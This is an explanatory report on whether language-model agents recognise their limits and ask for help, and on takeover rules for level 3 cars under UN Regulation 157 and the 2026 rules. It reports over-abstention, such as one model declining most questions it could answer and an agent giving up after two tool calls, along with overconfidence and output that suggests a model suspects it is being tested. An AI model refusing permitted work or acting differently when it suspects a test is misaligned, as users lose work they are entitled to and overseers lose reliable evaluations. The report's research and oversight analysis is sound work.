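The same calculation works if the slower check is a person. A car that slows to 55 km/h when its detector first detects a possible problem can give the driver five seconds to respond and still stop within the clear distance if the driver doesn't. But always being able to stop in that distance doesn't necessarily make stopping safe, because the formula covers only what is in front of the car. On a motorway in fog, a car that slows sharply or stops in its lane may be hit from behind.

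## Whether language-model agents notice their limits and ask for help

A carmaker can list the roads and weather in which its driving system should work, but nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose agent, because people use it for tasks its developers never specified. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that testing long sequences of actions costs far more than testing single answers, so most companies that deploy agents can't afford reliable test coverage.

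Benchmarks give a rough idea of what an agent can do. One common summary is the time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Zhu and Cai warn against reading it as the time an agent can safely work unattended. An agent with a two-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person two hours, and the horizon can't be used to predict which tasks it will fail.

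Researchers therefore use signals other than a declared boundary. An agent can estimate its chance of completing the task or its confidence in the next step, and it can check whether the user has left out something it needs. Developers can also limit what the agent may do without approval.

### Robots that ask when several options survive

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, an early attempt to use confidence in a step to decide when a robot should ask for help. KnowNo was built for robots that follow written instructions. Suppose a user tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model lists four possible next steps, and the program adds "an option not listed here". The model then scores each option, and the scores add up to one.

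The robot needs a rule for how high a second option's score must be before it asks. The raw scores can't supply one, because the model may be overconfident. Ren and colleagues used conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the threshold from earlier cases:

1. Collect N calibration cases, each with the correct option marked by a person.
2. For each case, take the score f that the model gave the correct option and compute 1 − f. A high value means the model did badly.
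3. Choose a tolerable error rate ε. Sort the values from low to high and take the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, rounding up. Call it u.
4. In a new situation, keep every option that scores at least 1 − u.
5. If exactly one option survives, carry it out. Otherwise, ask a person.

With 19 calibration cases and a 20% error rate, the position is (19 + 1) × 0.8 = 16. The sixteenth-lowest value of 1 − f belongs to the case with the fourth-lowest score for the correct option. If the four lowest of these scores are 0.08, 0.15, 0.22 and 0.30, the threshold is 0.30.

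| Instruction | Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | All other options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the bowl in the microwave" | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | Two survive, so the robot asks |
| "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | One survives, so the robot acts |

If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the cases are ranked by the score of their correct option. The chance that its correct option scores below the fourth-lowest old score is therefore 4 in 20, which is the chosen error rate. In the other 80% of cases the correct option stays on the list, and either the robot carries it out or a person picks it. This holds however badly the model estimates its own confidence. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores the whole sequence by its lowest-scoring step, so the error rate applies to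 the whole task rather than to each step.

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which appeared in the model's instructions. The arm completed 74% of the tasks, against a target of 75%, compared with 38% when it could not ask for help. But it asked for help at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials, so a person had to be available nearly all the time. When Ren and colleagues switched to a weaker language model for a kitchen task, KnowNo still met its target for choosing the right plan, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, up from 67%.

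The guarantee covers only the choice of plan. In the kitchen, the original model's plans were right 87% of the time when it had help, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a plan. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly.

A more serious limit is that the method requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases, and they stop doing so when the robot leaves its validated domain. In a kitchen full of unfamiliar utensils, the correct option might score below the 0.30 cutoff in half of all situations. The method would then discard the correct option half the time, although the designer asked for an error rate of 20%. If only one option survives and it is wrong, the robot acts on it without asking for help and fails silently.

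Statisticians have developed partial fixes. One gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. This works only if somebody knows how much more common such cases have become, and if the calibration set contains some of them. Another lowers the threshold after every error and raises it slightly after every success, which brings the error rate back to the target over a long run. This method requires feedback on whether each choice was right, and because it corrects only after errors, it would not protect the robot on its first task in the new kitchen.

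### Predicting success at a whole task

KnowNo assesses one decision at a time. For a longer job, researchers ask the agent for the probability that it will succeed overall, then compare its estimates with the results. An agent can be too optimistic on average and still give higher estimates to the tasks it will complete. A user can correct for that optimism, but no correction can distinguish successes from failures if both get the same estimates. AUROC measures how well the estimates separate the two, as the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure.

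In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested models from 2025 and earlier on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at identifying which tasks they could solve.

Barkan and colleagues then offered the models nine contracts in sequence. Each contract paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for a wrong one, and a model could solve about half of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. All the models made approximately rational choices given their own estimates of their chances of success. Their losses came from errors in those estimates, so a better rule for when to ask for help would not have reduced them much.

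In a third experiment, with 499 larger programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked agents to re-estimate their chance of success after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 100 difficult programming tasks with models that were new at the start of 2026. A separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after inspecting the finished code.

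| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% |

Seeing the finished code did not improve the estimates and may have made them worse, perhaps because plausible code is reassuring. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, as could the margin by which the later estimates beat guessing. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, so a rule to call a person whenever the estimate fell below 70% would have missed those failures.

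Claude's average estimate during the work fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much in the runs that succeeded as in those that failed. Alerting the user based on this decline would therefore mostly reflect how long the agent had been working.

Later models still have trouble noticing when something goes wrong midway through a task. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 100 household tasks in a simulator. The simulator sometimes made the agent drop an object or left a door shut after the agent had tried to open it. It gave no error message, but the next image and list of visible objects usually showed what had happened. After each action, the agent reported what it had achieved so far, what had just changed and whether it expected to finish.

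The models recognised real progress fairly well but often missed setbacks. In one run, DeepSeek's model correctly reported picking up a mop. When the simulator made it drop the mop, the model reported with 99% confidence that nothing relevant had changed. Late in the tasks, the models overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points. Their forecast of the final result stayed the same from one report to the next seven times out of eight, and about 91% of those unchanged forecasts predicted complete success.

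The models' confidence was nevertheless informative. Its AUROC ranged from 63% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 93% (GPT-6.1 Terra) for judgements of current progress, and from 53% to 83% for judgements of what the last action had changed. Confidence was therefore less useful for detecting that something had just gone wrong, which matters most when a system leaves its validated domain.

Forecasts of the final result made partway through a task had an AUROC of 72% to 81%, well above Kaddour and colleagues' figures. The tasks may explain the difference, so it doesn't prove that newer models predict their own success better. The household tasks varied widely in difficulty, which makes them easier to rank than uniformly hard programming tasks, and the household agents could see much of what they had to judge.

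In tests of agents on long, specialised tasks, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that the amount of reasoning had virtually no effect on how much agents overestimated their scores, but giving them better information reduced the error. If this holds generally, a developer who wants earlier warnings should first improve what the agent can observe.

### Declining to answer

A simpler test of whether a model recognises its limits is to ask it a question that has no good answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. A good response points out what is missing or expresses doubt.

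The 20 models tested included GPT-4o and o1, which were among the strongest. Performance at declining unanswerable questions ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a medical set with missing details. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Models with extra training in reasoning declined unanswerable questions 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. They often invented the details missing from the questions.

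Some of these models expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it. If so, a detector that reads the model's reasoning or internal signals might catch cases that the final answer doesn't reveal. It would also raise more false alarms. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, more of the abstentions were unwarranted.

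Some late-2026 models have the opposite problem. *FinCutBench* (2026) asked several models 1,800 multiple-choice finance questions three times each, first requiring an answer and then allowing "I don't know".

| Model | Right when required to answer | Declined when allowed | Right when it chose to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 63.7% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 75.6% |
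| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.5% | 84.6% | 69.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 98.4% |

Astra was almost always right when it chose to answer, but it answered fewer than 4% of the questions. Random guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, so if Astra knew some answers and guessed the rest, a score of 53.8% means it knew about 38% (0.38 + 0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.54). It therefore declined roughly nine in ten of the questions it could have answered. Partial knowledge would change the estimate somewhat, but an overseer would still receive many unnecessary requests for help.

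A model can also decline often and still be poor at distinguishing questions it should decline from those it should answer. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models two versions of 194 questions about Arctic research. One version included the correct answer, the other replaced it with a wrong one, and both allowed the model to abstain. When the correct answer was present, the models declined between 0% and 63% of the time. Removing it raised the rate by only five percentage points on average. The largest increase was 11 points, for Astra, and only Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed a statistically clear change.

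The design partly explains the small average. A model can notice that the correct answer is missing only if it knows the answer. When it doesn't, abstaining is sensible in both versions, yet Wilcox and colleagues count it as a mistake whenever the correct answer is on the list. Their result shows that the models rarely spotted the missing answer, but not whether they misjudged their own knowledge.

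A model can decline unanswerable questions without also declining many answerable ones. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested agents on questions about satellite images, including 12 for which the available evidence was insufficient. Over three runs of each of these 12, Claude Opus 5.5 declined 35 times out of 36 and Astra all 36 times. On questions about recognising something in the images, Opus declined 4.2% of the time and Astra 38.8%. Astra typically gave up after two tool calls, mostly without opening an image. It declined 25 of these recognition questions in all three runs, and Opus answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.

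Some recent models are less cautious. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the correct answers from questions in six benchmarks. Gemini 3.8 Flash still answered 17% to 54% of the questions, depending on the benchmark, and the Qwen models answered at least 90%. Switching an agent to a different model may therefore change how often the agent asks for help far more than how well it performs.

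### Asking about an incomplete task

Agents face a harder choice than whether to answer or decline, because they can also ask for missing information and carry on. Researchers usually test this by removing details from a task and having a second language model play the user. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), for example, a coding agent gets a shortened description of a software fault. The simulated user has the full description, answers relevant questions, and stops after three exchanges.

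*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested computer-use agents with simulated users who had different habits. On information-finding tasks, where users left out the most, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of cases.

The agents' questions were an unreliable sign that information was missing. The models asked 609 questions in total, of which 24% were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest had nothing to do with the task's requirements.

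On tasks that required the agent to act, the user's wording strongly affected how often it asked the user something. Agents asked in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review the action first, mostly to get confirmation, but in only 16% of cases where the user told them to go ahead. This shows that agents can follow an instruction to stop and check, but it is weaker evidence that they recognise by themselves when they should.

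It is unclear how much the questions helped. *PersonaCUABench* compared runs of the same task with and without a question, and asking was associated with better results for four models and worse results for five. The simulated users were partly responsible, because 9% of their answers contradicted the task. Real users also give wrong or incomplete answers, but perhaps not at the same rate.

How often an agent asks for clarification also depends on its harness, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. *AM-Bench* (2026) ran every combination of five models and four harnesses on incomplete versions of 48 tasks. Over 20,160 runs, the rate of asking varied more between harnesses than between models. This helps developers, because a harness is much easier to change than a model. But they can't measure how often a model asks in one product and assume that the result holds in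 every other.

These experiments mostly measure whether an agent asked at all. In the earlier example of a customer database, an agent that asked only after deleting records would succeed in such a test, but its question would come too late for the user. Asking at the start would catch an omission in the instructions but not a new record format that appears an hour into the work. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that agents often miss changes of this kind.

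Test results may also predict behavior in ordinary use less well than they used to, because some recent models produce output suggesting that this might be a test.

### Why training can favour a guess

Developers train many models by trial and error, using a program to check answers and reward the correct ones. If a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, guessing never scores worse than asking for help, however unsure the model is. A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by asking.

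A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a mistake costs k points and asking costs nothing, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)k on average. Guessing then pays only if

p > k / (1 + k).

If the penalty k for a wrong answer is 1, the model should ask whenever it is less than 50% sure, and if k is 9, whenever it is less than 90% sure. This is a form of Chow's rule for classifiers. A larger penalty makes the model more cautious but doesn't by itself make it better at telling which answers are right. Astra's results on the finance questions look like those of a model with a very high confidence threshold, but the cause may be different.

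Kirichenko and colleagues found some direct evidence that such rewards matter by testing one model, Tülu 3, after each stage of its training. The early stages generally made it better at declining unanswerable questions, though worse when a question lacked necessary context. The last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, reduced its tendency to decline. When they gave a different reasoning model more time to think, its accuracy rose while its ability to decline stayed the same or got worse. They suspect the reward pushes models towards confident answers. The experiments fit this explanation but don't isolate the reward's effect, because the last stage also changed what the model practised.

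Developers can instead reward honest estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence c at each step that it would eventually complete the task. With Y = 1 for success and Y = 0 for failure, the reward for confidence was

1 − (c − Y)².

If the true chance of success is 30%, a model that gives an estimate of 90% scores 0.43 on average, and one that gives 30% scores 0.79. The average score is highest when the estimate equals the true probability.

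In an online shopping simulation, training on recorded attempts raised AUROC from 46% to 85%. In two text-based games, it rose from 52% to 68% and from 58% to 72%. The number of steps taken so far and the length of the model's output explain part of this gain. In the two games, they predicted success even better without the stated confidence. After Hathidara removed the influence of both, AUROC was 81% in the shopping simulation and 63% and 68% in the games, so some ability to predict success remained.

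Training the model while it played one of the games cut the average gap between its confidence and its results from 42 percentage points to below 12, and its success rate did not change. The model learned to recognise at the first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An agent trained this way could well refuse a job beyond its abilities, but it might not notice when a job it can do starts to go wrong.

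Training can also teach agents when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent to weigh the value of a clarifying question. It asked one for 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly chose whether to ask or answer for 84% of all instructions, vague and clear. The instructions came from a single benchmark, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of vague requests.

Prompting is cheaper than training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when a model shouldn't answer made both ordinary and reasoning models decline more often, without making them refuse much more often when they should have answered. Kaddour and colleagues told the model that checked the code to look for bugs before estimating the chance that the code was correct. The share of failed tasks given an estimate of 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%, and the cost of a check rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

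For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad code equally. A simple formula fitted to past results corrected the overconfidence much better. The estimates fell more for bad code than for good code with Gemini (18 points against 5) and Claude (16 against 8), which would make the prompt useful for detecting bad code, but with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues also used a fitted formula to reduce overconfidence in all eight of their models. Like conformal prediction, such formulas rely on new tasks resembling past ones.

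### Limits that need no self-knowledge

A permission rule works even if the agent doesn't detect that it has reached its limits. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and found several such controls. In some systems, users can write their own rules for which actions need approval, and these override any setting that lets the agent approve its own actions. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, has a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as banks and email, in which the user must supervise it directly.

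Many systems also let the user interrupt the agent or take over its browser. Feng and colleagues point out that a stop button doesn't determine what happens to an action already in progress. Stopping immediately could leave a database half moved, but finishing the step could complete the mistake. The developer has to decide in advance which the agent should do, as a carmaker decides how a car comes to a stop.

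Such rules detect a type of action, regardless of whether the agent is doing it well. A rule that requires approval for every deletion will catch the disastrous one along with hundreds of harmless ones. Feng and colleagues warn that watch mode will disrupt people's work if it starts too often, and that a user who has to watch may still not pay attention. As with rare domain exits on the road, most requests will be unnecessary, and their value depends on how the person responds.

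### Whether the overseer can take over well

Unlike a moving car, a paused agent can usually wait for its user, so q, the chance of a response in time, is close to one. It is harder to keep pₒ, the chance of harm once the user has decided, low, because someone who returns to an agent after an hour has to work out what it has done, why it has stopped and what will follow from each possible answer.

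Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents make supervision unnecessarily hard. The user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time. Agents produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and the explanations may not reflect what drove the agent's actions. Requests for permission come so often that people stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

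They also apply Bainbridge's argument that automation erodes the skills people need when it fails. A programmer who delegates most coding gets less practice and knows less about the particular program, and so becomes a worse judge of the agent's output. Mitchell and colleagues add a risk that Bainbridge's industrial plants did not have. If developers treat users' approvals as evidence of good work and train on them, tired users will teach agents to produce plans that are easy to approve. This feedback loop is plausible, but they have not measured it in a deployed agent.

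Theirs is a position paper with no new experiment. Much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation, people's own reports, or studies of tasks such as essay writing. One objection they discuss is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise a series of actions already under way. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, although only long-term studies can show how much people improve.

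Observations of developers support the more modest claim that supervision takes a lot of work. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) draws on industry reports and surveys in which the effort of communicating with agents and checking their output often hindered users more than incorrect code did. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers sent an agent 269 prompts while working on 33 software issues, about eight per issue, and were satisfied with the final result for 16. These developers stayed in close contact with the agent throughout, so their experience can't show how well someone decides after an hour away from it.

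To measure that, researchers would need the equivalent of a driving-simulator experiment, in which they interrupt people at different points in an agent's work, ask for a decision, and record how long each person takes and whether the decision is right. Mitchell and colleagues propose something close to this for everyday use, which is to plant known errors in an agent's output and check whether the overseer catches them. If an overseer catches 14 out of 20, the estimated detection rate is 70%, but the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. Even so, a company would learn more from this than from counting approvals, which look the same whether or not anyone has read the request.

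Several of their other proposals would help a person regain context before deciding. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, instead of asking about each one. Software could check routine properties automatically, leaving the person with fewer decisions. For an important action, the interface could ask the user to record a view before showing the agent's recommendation. Each proposal takes time, but there is usually enough when the agent is paused. However, early evidence cited by Mitchell and colleagues suggests that users dislike designs that make them rely less on the AI.

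## What approval rules require of the warning and the fallback

In countries that apply UN vehicle rules, a carmaker needs an authority's approval before it can sell a level 3 car. The rules set times in seconds for parts of the warning and the fallback. Governments negotiated these times with advice from the industry, so they reflect what regulators thought cars and drivers could achieve and are not evidence that drivers take over safely in that time.

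The most detailed of these rules is UN Regulation 157, which came into force in January 2021. UN treaty records list 57 parties to it. The version that took effect in January 2023 covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, on roads where a barrier separates the two directions of traffic and pedestrians and cyclists are not allowed.

### The sequence in Regulation 157

Under paragraph 5.4.1, the system must first recognise every situation in which it has to return control to the driver. The carmaker declares the types of situation in its application, and a technical service, the body that carries out approval tests, assesses how the car handles them.

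No car could meet this requirement if it were read literally. No detector works for every kind of unfamiliar input, and the carmaker can list only the situations that people have thought of. A car could therefore pass its approval tests and still fail without giving a warning in a condition missing from the list.

The car must also request a takeover as soon as any condition for switching the system on is no longer met. For example, the driver must be available and wearing a seat belt, and the weather must allow the system to operate. The regulation doesn't define suitable weather, so the carmaker must specify it.

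Once the car has detected an exit, the regulation sets out what follows:

1. The car issues a takeover request with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration.
2. Within 4 seconds the warning becomes stronger. From then on it must include something the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary.
3. Meanwhile the system keeps driving. It may slow down, but it may not stop unless the situation requires it, for instance because something is blocking the lane.
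4. If the driver hasn't responded, the fallback starts, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the request.
5. The fallback brings the car to a standstill with its hazard lights on. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², and the driver can still take over while the car is slowing.
6. After the stop, the system switches off and stays unavailable until the driver restarts the car.

The fallback may start immediately after a severe failure, such as a loss of power or of the brakes.

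A system may drive faster than 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during its fallback. Regulators presumably considered stopping in the lane tolerable in a traffic jam but not at motorway speed. Even so, the car only has to stop in the safest place it can reach, which may still be its own lane.

### Planned exits

For a planned exit, such as the end of the approved road, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before it gets there if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, the distances are:

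waiting for the driver: 36.1 × 10 = 361 m

stopping at 4 m/s²: 36.1² / (2 × 4) = 163 m

The stop takes another 9 seconds, so the request has to come about 19 seconds and 524 metres before the exit.

| Speed | Travelled in 10 s | Stopping distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

The totals assume that the car holds its speed while it waits and then brakes as hard as the regulation normally allows. If a car at 130 km/h slowed at 1 m/s² during the wait, it would need 396 metres. If it held its speed and then braked more gently, at 2 m/s², it would need 687 metres.

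This part of the regulation is sound because the car is safe even if the driver takes more than ten seconds to respond or never responds. Detection is also easy if the map is right.

### Unplanned exits

For an unplanned exit, such as one caused by fog, the car must issue the request to take over "upon detection". The regulation sets no minimum distance at which the car must detect the exit. A general clause requires enough time for a safe transition to manual driving, without specifying how much.

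A fallback works only if d + s + w + f < T. Regulation 157 makes the signalling delay s close to zero, sets the wait w to at least 10 seconds, and affects the fallback time f by limiting braking. It sets no numerical limit on the detection delay d, so a car can meet every timing requirement and still warn the driver too late.

Suppose the car recognises dense fog only after entering it. It issues the takeover request at once, then has to keep driving for at least ten seconds in conditions where nobody has shown that it drives acceptably. Fog is not a severe failure, so the rules do not allow the fallback to start earlier. Other provisions reduce the danger by requiring the car to adapt its speed to the weather and always be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at the highest speed its sensors and the conditions allow. If those provisions work, the car should already be driving slowly.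 But they depend on the car recognising how far its sensors can see, and the fog puts that ability in doubt.

The carmaker can avoid this problem by building in a margin. If visibility is falling by 5 metres a second, it drops by 95 metres in the 19 seconds that the wait and the stop take at 130 km/h. A car that needs at least 200 metres of visibility to drive safely should therefore issue the request when visibility falls to about 295 metres. The margin causes some unnecessary requests, and it doesn't help if the car drives straight into a dense fog bank.

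Elsewhere the regulation is very precise about timing. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time needed to lose that difference by braking at 6 m/s², expressed as time to collision, and the second is a fixed allowance. If the car is closing at 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

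Regulators could write such a formula because position and speed describe every cut-in. No similar formula covers fog, roadworks and an approaching ambulance, which all count as unplanned events. That is probably why the regulation sets no detection distance for exits, but the largest uncertainty in the sequence still has no limit.

If a load falls off a truck just ahead, the regulation requires the car to carry out an emergency manoeuvre, braking fully if necessary, rather than rely on the driver. The car may delay switching the system off until the danger has passed, and it may weaken or ignore any driver input that would cause an imminent collision.

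### Checking the driver

While the system is driving, the car must check that the driver could respond to a takeover request. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car must request a takeover.

The car must also treat the driver as unavailable unless it has confirmed availability by at least two separate criteria within the last 30 seconds. These criteria can include blinking, deliberate movements of the head or body, and use of the driving controls. If the car can't confirm two of them, it must warn the driver immediately. If the driver doesn't react, it must request a takeover within 15 seconds.

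If a driver loses consciousness just after meeting both criteria, the regulation allows up to 30 seconds before the warning, 15 more before the takeover request and 10 more before the fallback. At 130 km/h, the car covers almost two kilometres in those 55 seconds. The delay matters little on a clear road where the system is working well, but if an unplanned exit occurred during that time, nobody could take over. Carmakers can choose shorter intervals, and the car is permitted to treat the driver as unavailable at any time.

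Level 3 permits reading, so a driver with a book should pass this test. The car checks for attention only at the takeover. If the driver responds to the takeover request by holding the wheel, the system switches off once it confirms that the driver is looking at the road or mirrors, or has turned their head towards the driving task. The drivers who crashed on Victor and colleagues' test track would have passed this check.

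Drivers need time after a takeover before they can steer steadily, and the regulation allows some help with this. The car may reduce its steering support gradually, and emergency braking must stay on. But the car must not switch automatically to an assistance mode that keeps controlling its steering or speed. Such a mode would help a driver whose steering is still unsteady, but it might also leave the driver unsure who is driving.

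### The global rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN vehicle forum adopted two broader texts on automated driving, Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. They contain largely the same requirements but belong to different treaties. Countries that apply Regulation 185 will recognise each other's approvals, whereas the global technical regulation is a model for national law.

Regulation 185 was not yet in force at the beginning of December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, by late January 2027. The regulation would take effect on the day of its adoption.

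The global technical regulation has no direct force either. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, each country that has signed the treaty is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the regulation. A country that decides it can't do so gives the reason in writing. NHTSA is meanwhile updating its own voluntary guidance.

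Both texts call features that need a fallback user ADSF-1 and the rest ADSF-2. According to AUTOCRYPT, an ADSF-1 feature must check that the user is ready before it hands over control. If nobody is available or the user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", usually by stopping. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises SAE International's proposed explanation of what happens after an ODD exit. Under that proposal, both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules.

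Neither text follows Regulation 157 in building the handover around fixed times. The law firm Sidley noted that the draft global regulation contained no objective, quantitative performance requirements. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, record an explanation from the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted them. The drafts rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on three other things:

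- a safety management system, meaning the carmaker's procedures for finding and controlling risks
- a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough in its operational design domain
- monitoring and reporting once the cars are on the road

In September and October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed more detailed rules on handovers. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the proposed changes. The table compares the main ones with Regulation 157.

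| | Regulation 157 | Proposed for the 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger warning | Within 4 s | If the user doesn't re-engage within an expected time |
| Activities on the car's own screens | Stop at the request | Stop when the handover starts |
| Too little time for a handover | Fallback after at least 10 s, except in severe failures | Fallback instead of a handover |
| Transfer of control | Steering support may fade gradually | Support fades gradually and can increase again if the car becomes unsafe |

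The third change would solve the problem of the car that has to wait in the fog. The fourth would help drivers whose steering takes time to settle, because the system could take control again. The same group also wants to clarify that an advance notice doesn't count as the start of a handover. A car could then warn of possible fog several minutes ahead without starting a countdown, as some takeover researchers recommend.

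None of these changes was in the rules when the group proposed them. A new working group will consider amendments on topics that include resuming control, and it has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

### China's standard

GlobalAutoRegs reports that China published its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026 for cars, buses and trucks with level 3 or level 4 systems. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. Some carmakers elsewhere have withdrawn their level 3 systems.

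China's national rule requires a level 3 system to monitor whether the fallback user is able to take over. If the user does not take over, the vehicle must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes during it. Regulation 157 requires that ability only above 60 km/h. China's delegate told the UN working party that the national rule builds on the draft global regulation and adds more detailed provisions. Chinese regulators evidently thought that a general framework was not enough for approving vehicles.

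### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes the most general approach. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must design each high-risk system so that overseers can understand the system's limits, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state.

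Article 14 specifies no times and does not require the system to detect that it has left its validated domain and call for help. An overseer may therefore have to notice the exit unaided, and people in the driver experiments were slow to do this. The article does require that overseers can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but awareness alone may not help them notice sooner.

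A single time limit is unlikely to suit both a credit assessment and a medical device. Software agents can usually wait, so a rule could instead require approval before they take any irreversible action. Article 14 contains no such general requirement, and an agent that only tidies a customer database would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

The article doesn't apply directly to cars either. They fall under vehicle legislation, in which EU lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account. The duties for high-risk systems have also been postponed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI that is part of products already covered by EU safety law, 2 August 2028.

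### Prescribed seconds or a safety case

The main advantage of a prescribed time is that anyone can check it. A test engineer with a stopwatch can tell whether the warning becomes stronger within 4 seconds, and a carmaker can't argue that its drivers need only 3 seconds before the fallback. Drivers who change cars also get a similar sequence of warnings.

A single warning time has to cover very different situations. Ten seconds may be more than enough for an alert driver in a slow queue but too short for someone who has just woken up. A fixed time can also prevent a better response, as when Regulation 157 makes a car in fog wait before it begins to stop. Carmakers also have little reason to offer more than the minimum once a rule sets one.

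A safety case lets the carmaker set times that suit its own sensors, speeds and drivers. The carmaker can also use it to address detection, for which no single number would work. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick welcomed the 2026 rules partly because they don't favour any particular technology or use. This flexibility will matter more if carmakers adopt systems in which one AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions, since a rule written for separate components may not fit such systems.

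Some made-up figures show how much detection matters. Suppose a car misses 5% of its exits, 1% of drivers don't respond to a request in time, and the fallback fails in 1% of the cases where the car needs it. If these failures are independent, the share of exits in which neither the driver nor the fallback provides protection is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 5.01%.

Halving the share of missed exits would roughly halve this total, while halving the share of slow drivers would reduce it by only about 0.005 percentage points. Not every missed exit leads to harm, because the car may cope anyway. But a longer prescribed wait would barely make this car safer, whereas a good safety case would have to address the missed exits.

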